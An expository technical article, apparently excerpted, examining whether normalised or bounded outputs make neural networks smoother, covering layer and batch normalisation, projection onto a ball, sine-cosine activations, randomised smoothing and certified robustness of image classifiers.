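Without normalisation, a network can use the input itself as its features, with a slope of 1, and separate the classes with three linear scores. Normalising these features gives x/‖x‖, which is undefined at the centre and has a slope that grows without limit near it. Any other continuous two-feature network that classifies the rim correctly must also produce a zero feature vector somewhere in the disc.

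Adding a third feature, fixed at 1, removes the obstacle. The centre of the disc now maps to the pole of an ordinary sphere, and the rim maps to a circle of latitude, which can shrink to the pole without leaving the surface. The vector (x₁, x₂, 1) always has a length of at least 1, so normalising it never increases distances, and the whole function has a slope of at most 1. Three prototypes spaced evenly around the equator still classify the rim correctly.

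This obstacle can arise with d features only if the data wrap around a sphere of at least d − 1 dimensions. Image classifiers often have hundreds of features, so short feature vectors are probably a more common problem for them.

### Normalising at every layer

Many deep networks normalise between layers as well, so small differences can grow at each layer. Consider the stabilised function z/√(‖z‖² + 0.01), whose slope at zero is 10. Applying it five times lengthens a vector from 0.00001 to 0.0001, then to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.71. Two opposite vectors of the original length start 0.00002 apart and end 1.41 apart after five layers, although no output is longer than 1.

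*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its values across a batch of examples. The paper treats a batch as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by a weight matrix, then divides every column by its length. The distance between two batches is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries.

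Their theorem covers batches with k examples and k features, where k is at least 2. It leaves out activation functions, offsets and the subtraction of means. For every depth m, it shows that some choice of orthogonal weight matrices gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least

C·exp(γm),

where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m. Because the weights are orthogonal, the linear steps do not stretch anything. After each layer, the whole batch also has a length of exactly √k. The outputs of every layer therefore lie on a sphere, and only the normalisation can make the network steep.

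The proof compares two nearly identical batches, one whose columns are barely independent and one in which a column is a linear combination of the others. The second batch therefore has rank k − 1, where rank is the number of independent columns. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix and rescaling columns cannot increase the rank, so this batch never reaches rank k.

Suitable weights can, however, spread the columns of the full-rank batch slightly farther apart at each layer. Soleymani and colleagues measure this spread by its isotropy, which for two columns is the sine of the angle between them. Applying a random orthogonal matrix and then normalising increases the isotropy on average by at least a fixed factor r, until it reaches a chosen level. Some matrix must increase it by at least the average, and the proof uses such a matrix at each layer. Once the columns are well spread, the batch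 is at least a fixed distance from every matrix of lower rank. The two outputs are then far apart, even though the inputs were exponentially close.

The guaranteed growth is slow. For two features and m layers, the constants in the proof give a lower bound of about 0.7·r^m, with r below 16/15. This bound is less than 2.6 for 20 layers and less than 450 for 100.

Even one layer can be much steeper than this if it has no stabiliser. Take a batch with the examples (1, 1) and (0.01, −0.01), and let the layer compute the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2. The columns become (1.41, 0) and (0, 0.014), which normalisation turns into (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the second example changes to (−0.01, 0.01), the normalised second column becomes (0, −1). The input has moved by 0.028 and the output by 2, which is 71 times as far. Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers raises this ratio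 without limit. Depth matters more when a stabiliser limits the slope of each layer. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion still holds with a stabiliser.

The theorem also extends to wider networks, to normalisation that subtracts the mean, and to ReLU. The ReLU version adds 2 to every normalised feature, so ReLU receives only positive numbers and leaves them unchanged. A similar theorem shows that the output can be exponentially sensitive to changes in the weights, which weakens some guarantees about training.

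A steep function isn't necessarily easy to attack, so the paper also constructs an adversarial example. It adds a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The lower-rank batch then has a margin that does not shrink with depth, but an exponentially small change to the batch flips its label. This is a real failure of robustness, although the proof chooses both the weights and the input to produce it, and the input is a whole batch rather than one image.

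### Experiments on depth and rank

In an experiment with two features, the ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth for input pairs constructed as in the proof. For random pairs of nearby inputs, it barely changed with depth, even at the 95th percentile. Extreme steepness is therefore rare, but its rarity offers limited protection against an attacker who can search for it.

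Soleymani and colleagues then tested whether rank matters for real images. They treated each image as a matrix of pixel values, which typically has most of its variation in a few directions, and added four kinds of noise at equal strength. Independent noise on every pixel creates new directions and makes the matrix full rank. Noise on the singular values changes only the strength of existing directions. Of the other two kinds, one adds the same random pattern to every row and the other adds the same random pattern to every column.

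They tested a ResNet-56 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Noise on the singular values generally did the least damage to accuracy, confidence and margins, as they had predicted.

However, the experiment is only loosely connected to the theorem, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch and the experiment varies the rank of a single image's pixels. Row and column noise tended to do more damage than noise on the singular values, even though it often kept the image's effective rank the same or lowered it. New directions in the pixel matrix therefore cannot fully explain the damage.

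They also compared networks with and without batch normalisation on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under very weak noise, but their accuracy fell sharply as the noise grew, while the others declined more gradually. All of these image tests used random noise, so they do not measure accuracy under attack.

### When normalisation reduces the slope

Than (2025) argues in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* that normalisation layers can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially. This is compatible with the results of Soleymani's group, because both findings depend on how much the features vary. Batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation σ, which reduces the slope for features that vary a lot and increases it for those that hardly vary. A trained network normally uses values of σ stored from the training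 data, so each feature has a fixed slope of 1/σ.

Than found that features often vary widely in trained networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the 20 batch-normalisation layers reduced an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 10²⁵. Than puts the product of the weight norms for ResNet-18 at around 10⁵⁰, so the combined bound is still about 10²⁵, far too large to certify anything.

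The reduction also partly cancels an increase in the weights. If a layer's weights double, σ doubles and 1/σ halves, so normalisation appears to reduce the slope by twice as much. But the network computes the same function as before, apart from the small effect of the stabiliser. A small 1/σ therefore does not by itself show that normalisation has made the network smoother.

### Layer normalisation

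Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually use layer normalisation. For each feature vector separately, it subtracts the mean of the D features, leaving a vector y, and divides y by its standard deviation, ‖y‖/√D. The result, before any learned rescaling, is √D·N(y), a point on a sphere of radius √D. The slope is therefore 1 divided by the standard deviation, so it grows without limit as the features approach the same value. In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) derive the Jacobian and blame this for unstable training.

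Features of 5, 5, 5.001 and 4.999 have a standard deviation of about 0.0007, which gives a slope of about 1,400. In practice, designers add a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the slope is then at most 1/√ε, or 316 for the common choice of ε = 0.00001. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) also describes the resulting constant as very large. For ten such layers, these limits multiply to 10²⁵, even if everything between the layers is 1-Lipschitz.

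Qi and colleagues replace layer normalisation with a step called CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and multiplies by D/(D − 1), where D is the number of features, but does not divide by a length. Its Lipschitz constant is D/(D − 1), or about 1.003 for 384 features, but its output is no longer bounded. Their attention layers still normalise vectors, with a stabiliser ε, and every term in the bound on these layers' Lipschitz constant contains the factor 1/√ε.

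One of their networks reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual slow increase in the learning rate at the start of training. They aimed for stable training rather than certified robustness. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

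## Which designs give both a bounded output and a proven slope?

Dividing a feature vector by its length fixes the length of the output but doesn't limit the slope, because two short vectors that start close together can end up far apart. Four other designs have a proven limit on the slope. The first replaces the sphere with the solid ball inside it, and the second fixes the length of the class weights instead of the features. The third wraps each feature around a circle at constant speed, and the fourth averages a bounded output over random noise.

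### Projection onto a ball

Projection onto the unit ball maps each vector to the nearest point of the ball. It leaves a vector unchanged if its length is at most 1 and otherwise shortens it to length 1. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) therefore stay 0.02 apart, whereas normalisation moves them 2 apart.

Projection never increases a distance, because the ball is convex. Suppose it sends a to p and b to q. The straight line from p to q lies inside the ball. If this line made an acute angle with the line from p to a, a short step along it would reach a point of the ball nearer to a than p is, which is impossible. So

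(a − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0, and likewise (b − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives

‖p − q‖² ≤ (a − b)·(p − q) ≤ ‖a − b‖ ‖p − q‖,

which means that p and q are no farther apart than a and b. The argument fails for a sphere because a sphere isn't convex: the straight line between two of its points leaves the surface.

*LipSim* combines this projection with a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor to estimate how similar two images look to a person. It measures the difference between them as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. In the main test, the network receives a reference image and two variations of it, and must pick the variation that people judged closer to the reference. The attacker may alter only the reference.

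Although the network projects its features onto the ball, its robustness theorem assumes they have length exactly 1. Projection guarantees this only if their length was at least 1 beforehand, in which case it gives the same result as normalisation. The network therefore adds a fixed vector to the features to lengthen them, and gives no answer if they are still too short. It gave an answer for every input from NIGHT, the dataset used for the main test.

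Let u be the features of the reference, and v₀ and v₁ those of the two variations. The network compares u·v₀ with u·v₁. Altering the reference by δ moves u by at most ‖δ‖, so the choice stays the same as long as

‖δ‖ < |u·(v₀ − v₁)| / ‖v₀ − v₁‖.

An attack could still pull the features inside the ball, but it could not reverse the choice between the two variations. The projected vector still moves by at most ‖δ‖, so u·(v₀ − v₁) keeps its sign, and dividing by the new length to get the cosines does not change that sign. The attack could, however, make the network decline to answer, and it could change the measured difference by slightly more than ‖δ‖.

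The version of LipSim with the highest certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 agreed with people on 82.9% of unaltered examples. Its certified accuracy was 66.4% at that radius, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. If each variation is the right answer about half the time, always picking the first one gets about 50% at every radius, and only LipSim's figure at 36/255 is higher than that.

LipSim did much better under attack. Its designers attacked a version with smaller margins, using a stronger variant of PGD, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.9% for l2 changes of 0.5 and to 72.2% for changes of 2. DreamSim, the ordinary network that LipSim learned to imitate, fell from 96.2% to 46.3% and 0.9% for the same sizes of change. However, the proof guarantees little of LipSim's apparent robustness, since the attacked version has a certified accuracy of only 11.2% for changes of 108/255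 (about 0.42).

### Class weights of unit length

Sahil Singla and co-workers fix the length of the class weights in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, a method they call last layer normalisation. A 1-Lipschitz feature extractor produces z, and class j gets the score w_j·z + b_j, where w_j has length 1. Since z moves no farther than the input, the lead of class y over class j changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ per unit of input change, and the certified radius is the smallest value of

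(score of y − score of j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

over all rival classes j.

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks also kept the class weight vectors at right angles to each other. Any two of them are then √2 apart, which gives the usual radius of margin/√2. But training cannot turn one class's vector without turning others to keep the right angles, and this becomes more restrictive as the number of classes grows. Last layer normalisation doesn't require right angles, so each vector can turn independently.

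The formula is valid for weights of any length, but Singla's group found that unrestricted weights grew long and the certificates shrank. They attribute this to the larger denominators. But length alone cannot be the cause, since doubling all the weights and offsets also doubles the leads and leaves the certificates unchanged. More likely, longer weights act like a larger scale s, which lets training lower the loss without moving the features farther from the boundaries.

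On CIFAR-100, last layer normalisation raised the accuracy of a 15-layer network from 42.9% to 47.7%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. The method improved networks at all eight depths tested, though the 40-layer network gained only 1.7 points in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of a hundred, it brought no significant gain. This fits the explanation that right angles are a problem mainly when there are many classes.

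This design sets no explicit limit on the length of the features, but they are still bounded because pixel values are. Every CIFAR-10 image lies within √3072/2, or about 27.7, of a uniformly grey image, so a 1-Lipschitz extractor keeps all features within 27.7 of the grey image's features. Any network with a limited slope has bounded outputs when its inputs are bounded.

Projecting the features onto a ball of radius R before the last layer tightens the bound and keeps the formula valid. Without offsets, the lead of y over j is then at most R‖w_y − w_j‖, so no certified radius can exceed R. A unit ball still allows the usual test radii, which go up to 108/255, but it would rule out the radius of 2.29 that a distance-based classifier could certify for most CIFAR-10 images.

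### Wrapping each feature around a circle

The point (cos x, sin x) travels around a circle of radius 1 exactly as fast as x changes. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this map as an activation function, replacing each number x_i in a feature vector with the pair (cos x_i, sin x_i). A vector of n numbers becomes a vector of 2n numbers that always lies on a sphere of radius √n.

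Unlike normalisation, this map has a slope of 1 everywhere. Column i of its Jacobian J contains −sin x_i, cos x_i and zeros, so its length is √(sin² x_i + cos² x_i) = 1. Different columns have their nonzero entries in different rows, so they are orthogonal. Therefore JᵀJ = I, and every singular value is 1. The map sends two values a and b to points 2|sin((a − b)/2)| apart, which is never more than |a − b|. It can lose information, because values 2π apart give the same output.

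The point (cos kx, sin kx) moves k times as fast. To allow other frequencies without this extra steepness, the network uses

(λ cos(x/λ), λ sin(x/λ)),

where training chooses a positive λ for each feature. A small λ makes the point go round more often, but on a smaller circle, so its speed is still 1.

After a first linear layer W, each later layer computes A·c + B·s, where c and s are the lists of cosines and sines. The activation's constant is 1, so the whole network satisfies

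L ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖[A₁ B₁]‖ · … · ‖[A_K B_K]‖,

where [A B] is the matrix formed by placing A and B side by side. The last linear layer takes the output off the sphere but keeps it within a ball whose radius depends on [A_K B_K] and the λs.

The layers need no offsets before the activation, because sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x turns an offset into two weights. This can tighten the bound on the slope. For example, sin x + sin(x + π) is zero for every x, so its true slope is 0. An ordinary network that computes it with two sine units has two layers of norm √2, and the product of the norms gives a bound of 2. In the form that Kuang and colleagues use, the weights on cos x and sin x are A = sin 0 + sin π = 0 and B = cos 0 + cos π = 0, so the bound is 0.

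The training loss includes the bound, weighted by μ. Every 200 steps, μ is multiplied by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so the penalty rises if the bound exceeds the target.

On MNIST, this method was tested against four kinds of Lipschitz network at ten limits on L between 10 and 100, and it reached the lowest training loss at the seven largest. At a limit of 100, its loss was 2.5 times lower than that of the best of the four. Part of the gain came from the training procedure, since a ReLU network trained in the same way also beat all four at that limit. Using sine and cosine instead of ReLU made the loss between 1.8 and 12 times lower, depending on the limit.

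We can conclude little about robustness from these results, since Kuang and colleagues report neither certified accuracy nor attacks. Test accuracy on unaltered images was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit. The lowest losses may not correspond to the largest radii. If one rival class dominates, a small loss ℓ implies a lead of about ln(1/ℓ). The new method's loss of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ at L = 100 would then correspond to a lead of 18.6 and a radius of 18.6/(100√2), or 0.13. Its higher loss of 0.00055 at L = 10 would correspond to a larger radius of 0.53. At L = 10, the residual layer of Meunier's group had the lowest loss and the new method came fourth.

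The new method did better as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its reconstruction error on the training images was 12–24% lower than with principal component analysis, the best linear method. The other Lipschitz networks roughly matched the linear method or did worse. The slope limit in this test used a learned measure of distance, so it doesn't directly give an l2 certificate.

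### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing turns a bound on the output into a limit on slope. It takes a function F with values between 0 and 1, which may be arbitrarily steep, and replaces F(x) with

F̄(x) = the average of F(x + δ),

where each entry of δ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In a classifier, F is usually 1 if the network picks a given class and 0 if it doesn't, so F̄ is the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to that class.

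F̄ cannot jump, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same region. To find its steepest possible slope, write the average as the integral of F(t) times the Gaussian density centred on x. Only the density depends on x, so differentiating the integral never requires the slope of F. The result is a formula known as Stein's lemma, which *GREAT Score* (2023) uses to assess the robustness of classifiers:

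∇F̄(x) = (1/σ²) × the average of δ·F(x + δ).

The slope in the direction of a unit vector u is the average of (u·δ)F(x + δ), divided by σ². Because F must lie between 0 and 1, the average is largest when F is 1 wherever u·δ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. It then equals σ/√(2π), the average of a Gaussian variable with its negative values set to zero. Dividing by σ² gives

slope of F̄ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

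An F that steps from 0 to 1 reaches this limit, so no smaller limit holds for every F. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives a constant twice as large, because that part of its proof uses only the fact that the absolute value of F is at most 1, which also allows negative values.

The proof fails without a bound on F. Smoothing doesn't change the function 1000x, so its slope stays at 1000. If a function's values lie between a and b, its slope after smoothing is at most (b − a)/(σ√(2π)). The function tanh(1000x) also has a slope of 1000 at zero, but its values lie between −1 and 1, so smoothing with σ = 0.5 reduces its slope to at most 1.6.

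Smoothing also works on hyperspherical outputs. The component of a unit vector in any direction lies between −1 and 1, so the average vector has a slope of at most 2/(σ√(2π)). However, this average generally lies inside the sphere, and it is zero if the noise produces two opposite outputs equally often. Normalising the average would put it back on the sphere but make the slope unlimited near zero again.

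### The sharper result and the radius

When F̄ is close to 0 or 1, its slope must be less than 0.4/σ. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Salman and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(F̄(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

If F̄(x) = p, the average F̄ is steepest at x when F equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Its slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Applying Φ⁻¹ multiplies this slope by 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which leaves 1/σ.

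Suppose the network assigns noisy copies of x to the top class with probability p_A and to the runner-up with probability p_B. An attack of size ‖δ‖ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the rival's by at most the same amount. The certified radius is therefore

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this result differently in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They also showed that this radius is the largest anyone can certify from p_A and p_B alone, because some classifier with those probabilities fails just beyond it.

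With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The simpler slope limit gives only 0.50, because the lead, p_A − p_B = 0.8, could shrink by as much as 1.6 per unit of change in the input. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the two radii are 1.16 and 0.61.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) extends the sharper result to other ranges by first rescaling F to lie between 0 and 1. For example, an average cosine score of 0.8 becomes 0.9. With σ = 0.5, an attack of size 0.25 can lower Φ⁻¹ of this average from 1.28 to no less than 0.78, so the average cosine stays above 0.56.

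### What smoothing costs

Nobody can compute F̄ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from random samples. Salman's group certified each image using 100,000 noisy copies of it and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one pass and gives a certificate that does not depend on chance.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is about 2.5σ.

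A smoother base network can reduce the number of samples needed. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) note in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* that if F has Lipschitz constant L, the variance of its noisy outputs is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.25 and L = 0.4, the standard deviation is at most 0.1, whereas for a yes-or-no vote it can be 0.5. Because the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, F may need up to 25 times fewer samples for the same error. To benefit from the lower variance, they average probabilities instead of votes and use a confidence bound that depends on the measured variance.

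The noise also lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. But more noise allows larger certified radii. At an l2 radius of 1, the network with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 37%, well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. The 37% comes from a sample of 500 test images, so it is uncertain by a few percentage points.

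Smoothing also leads on CIFAR-10. The best network from Salman's group certifies 68.2% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.435. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255, even with generated training images. Smoothing also works with any base network architecture.

### How the four designs compare

| Design | Bound on the output | What limits the slope | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
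| Projection onto a ball | A ball of chosen radius | A convex target and a 1-Lipschitz feature extractor | The ball's radius can limit the certified radius |
| Unit-length class weights | Comes from the bounded inputs | A 1-Lipschitz feature extractor | The features have no fixed length |
| Sine and cosine | A sphere after each activation, a ball at the end | Constant speed around each circle and known weight norms | Distant inputs can share an output |
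| Randomised smoothing | The range of the original function | Gaussian noise | Each certificate takes many samples and has a small chance of error |

In every case, the guarantee depends on something besides the bound on the output. A 1-Lipschitz feature extractor would keep its limit on slope without the ball or the unit-length weights, and the sine-cosine network gets its limit from the speed around the circles and the weight norms. Only randomised smoothing needs the bound to prove the limit, and its proof also needs the noise.

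## Can bounded outputs lead training to a smoother network?

A bound on the output could still make a network smoother through its effect on training. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the right class. If the logits are unbounded, this loss can keep falling as they grow, and larger logits usually have steeper slopes. Cosine scores with a fixed scale cannot keep growing, which removes one cause of steeper slopes during training.

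### Why the weights keep growing

Suppose a linear score w·x separates two classes of training examples perfectly. Doubling w doubles every margin and so lowers every example's loss. No finite w minimises the loss, and gradient descent keeps making w longer. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

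where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The Lipschitz constant of a linear score is the length of w, so it also rises without limit.

The slope rises slowly, however. For a single example at x = 1 with the loss exp(−w), training in very small steps from w = 0 gives a slope of w = log(1 + t) after training time t. The slope is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and only 13.8 at t = 1,000,000.

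*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by cⁿ for some fixed n. ReLU networks with n layers and no offsets have this property. Once the training loss is low enough to ensure that the network classifies every training example correctly, the length of the weight vector grows like (log t)^(1/n). The scores scale with the nth power of this length, so they grow like log t, as in the linear case. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small training steps.

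Even with an unbounded output, weight decay, which penalises large weights, keeps them finite, and so does ending training early.

### Steeper scores can come with more robustness

The main objection to the argument is that growing weights also raise the margins, and robustness depends on the ratio of margin to slope. A linear classifier can even become more robust as its Lipschitz constant rises.

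For example, take positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 3) and negative ones at (−1, 0) and (0, −3). Starting from w = 0, the first training step moves w in the direction (1, 3), which puts the boundary 0.32 away from the nearest examples. As training continues, the length of w grows without limit and w turns towards (3, 1), where all four examples are 0.95 from the boundary, three times the smallest distance after the first step.

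Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent turns a linear classifier towards the largest possible margin for weights of a given length. It converges very slowly. The error typically shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so the direction can keep improving long after the loss is tiny. Other training methods, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

For deep networks, Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by the nth power of the weight vector's length. They prove that a close approximation to this normalised margin never falls late in training. To test the effect on robustness, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for up to 10,000 passes through the data, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Between pass 38 and the end of training, the loss dropped from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸². They also tracked a version of the normalised margin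 that divides by the product of the layers' weight lengths, and it rose 21-fold over the same period. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 99.3% to 99.1%.

Lyu and Li then searched for the smallest l2 changes that would fool the network. After longer training, the network resisted the larger changes on more training and test images. The improvement was smaller than the rise in the normalised margin, though, and the last 9,000 passes added little. They suggest that the network's slope, measured with its weights rescaled to a fixed length, may also have changed. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that weight growth alone makes a network fragile.

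### When training leads to a fragile network

A large margin relative to the length of the weights does not always mean a large distance to the boundary. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Their theorem concerns m training examples with d input numbers each. Every example has length √d, and each class has at least a share c of the examples. If P is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples, the theorem requires

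m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(P + 1)),

so the examples must be few and nearly at right angles. Training must use very small steps and reach a stage where it classifies every example correctly. The weights then converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalised margin. At any such point, a single vector z, added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, changes the label of every training example. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). Yet another network of the same type can classify the same data and withstand changes of the order of √d.

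A version of their example with d = 10,000 and m = 3,000 shows how this happens. Each training example has the value 100 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. Half the training examples are positive and half are negative. Both networks below have one hidden unit per training example, which adds to the score for a positive example and subtracts from it for a negative one.

In the first network, the unit for example x_j computes ReLU(2x_j·x/d − 1). It outputs 1 for x_j. For every other example, the ReLU's input is −1, well below 0, so the unit outputs 0. An attacker must change an example by at least 50 to change its label.

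In the second network, the unit computes ReLU(x_j·x/d). It also outputs 1 for its own example, but its input is exactly zero for every other example. A small change can therefore slightly activate all 1,500 units of the opposite class, and their outputs add up. A change of about 2.6 is enough to bring the score to zero. Both networks give every example a margin of 1, but near the examples the slope is 0.02 in the first network and reaches at least 0.39 in the second. The second network has the larger normalised margin because its weights are smaller.

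Training can therefore favour the network that is steeper despite its smaller weights. In experiments with random inputs, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with far more examples than the theorem allows, and for networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units. The results cover robustness on the training examples, which should be easier to achieve than robustness on new ones.

The theorem assumes unbounded scores, so it doesn't establish whether training with cosine scores would find the robust network. It does show that limiting weight size would not be enough, because the two networks differ in where their units become active.

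### A floor under the loss

With cosine scores, the loss cannot fall to zero, because the right class can lead the others by only a limited amount. Suppose there are k classes with equally many examples, unit-length prototypes w_j and normalised features u. The loss for an input of class y is

log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−s(w_y − w_j)·u) ).

For a given average lead over the other classes, this is smallest when all the leads are equal, because the exponential is convex. If W is the sum of all the prototypes, the average lead is (k·w_y − W)·u/(k − 1), which cannot exceed ‖k·w_y − W‖/(k − 1). Averaged over the classes, the squared length of k·w_y − W is k² − ‖W‖², so its average length is at most k. The average lead across the whole dataset is therefore at most k/(k − 1), and the average loss is at least

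log( 1 + (k − 1) exp(−s·k/(k − 1)) ).

Training reaches this floor when the prototypes are equally far apart and sum to zero, and every input's features equal the prototype of its class. This arrangement needs at least k − 1 features. With ten classes, the cosine between any two prototypes is −1/9, so the lead is 10/9, or about 1.11. At s = 1, the floor is log(1 + 9·exp(−1.11)) = 1.38, and the right class gets a probability of only 25%. At s = 15, the floor is almost zero.

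The table shows how the floor depends on s. For ten classes, the last two columns show how much the loss falls per unit of extra lead when the right class leads every other class by 0.5 and by 1.11.

| Scale s | Floor, 10 classes | Floor, 1,000 classes | Fall in loss at a lead of 0.5 | Fall in loss at a lead of 1.11 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.38 | 5.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 0.17 |
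| 15 | 0.0000005 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.000008 |

At s = 1, increasing the lead lowers the loss almost as much near the end of the lead's range as it does halfway through, so training keeps separating the classes until they can't get any farther apart on the sphere. At s = 15, increasing the lead beyond 0.5 barely lowers the loss, so the features can stay far from their prototypes.

*CosFace* (2018), a method for face recognition, recommends a fixed and fairly large s, with a minimum that depends on the probability the designer wants. For a probability of 99%, solving the formula above for s gives a minimum of 6.1 with ten classes and 11.5 with a thousand.

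The argument for bounded outputs also depends on keeping s fixed. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017) describes a design in which training can adjust the radius of the sphere, which plays the same role as s. Once the correct class has the highest score on every training example, raising s always lowers the loss. So s can grow without limit, as the weights of a linear classifier do, and the slope of the scores grows with it.

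### The earlier layers can still be steep

The loss depends only on the features of the training inputs, so it doesn't limit how quickly the features change between those inputs. Suppose a classifier has one input x and two classes, with training examples at x = −1 and x = 1. Its two normalised features lie on a circle, with the prototypes on opposite sides.

One network turns the features steadily from the first prototype to the second as x goes from −1 to 1, with a slope of π/2, or about 1.57. Another keeps them at the first prototype until x = 0.998 and then turns them through the half circle by x = 1, with a slope of about 1,570. Both reach the loss floor for every value of s. But the second network's boundary is at x = 0.999, so a change of just over 0.001 makes it misclassify the second example.

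A theorem in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* by Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020) separates the part of robustness that training on cosine scores can improve from the part that it leaves free. Suppose an attack changes an input's label from k to l, and let Z_k and Z_l be the two prototypes. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant L_z, the attack's size is at least

( ‖Z_l − Z_k‖ − a − b ) / L_z,

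where a is the distance from the original features to Z_k and b is the distance from the altered features to Z_l. Cosine training can move the prototypes apart and pull the training features towards them. For ten evenly spaced prototypes, ‖Z_l − Z_k‖ is 1.49. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, the attack must have a size of at least 0.99/L_z, but nothing in the loss keeps L_z small.

A small s can even require a steeper network when examples of different classes are close together. If the two examples are at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, then at s = 15, turning the features by 9° from the boundary on each side reduces the loss to 0.01, which requires a slope of about 15. At s = 1, the loss keeps falling until the features have turned by 90°, which requires a slope of about 157. Both networks can have their boundary at x = 0, so the steeper one is no easier to fool. In 1-Lipschitz networks, by contrast, the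 slope has a fixed limit, so a small s favours large certified radii.

### Feature lengths during training

Normalisation also changes how the features move during training. Because only the direction of the features z affects the output, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is perpendicular to z. This gradient shrinks as the features get longer, because the slope of normalisation contains the factor 1/‖z‖. *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification* (2018) warns that very short features can produce extremely large gradients and destabilise training.

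If training moved z directly, each step would be at right angles to z, so by Pythagoras's theorem z could only get longer. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) points out that this is a problem because training works best on short features. For example, if the perpendicular gradient has size 1 before the division by ‖z‖ and the learning rate is 0.1, features of length 1 turn by about 0.1 radians in one step. Features of length 10 turn by only 0.001 radians, because the step is ten times smaller and each unit of movement turns them ten times less.

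In a real network, training changes the weights instead, and one such change moves the features of many inputs. The features can therefore also get shorter, especially with weight decay.

Longer features reduce the slope of the normalisation step. But scaling up the extractor's output makes the extractor steeper by the same factor and leaves the normalised output unchanged, so the network becomes smoother only if the features' length grows by a larger factor than the extractor's slope.

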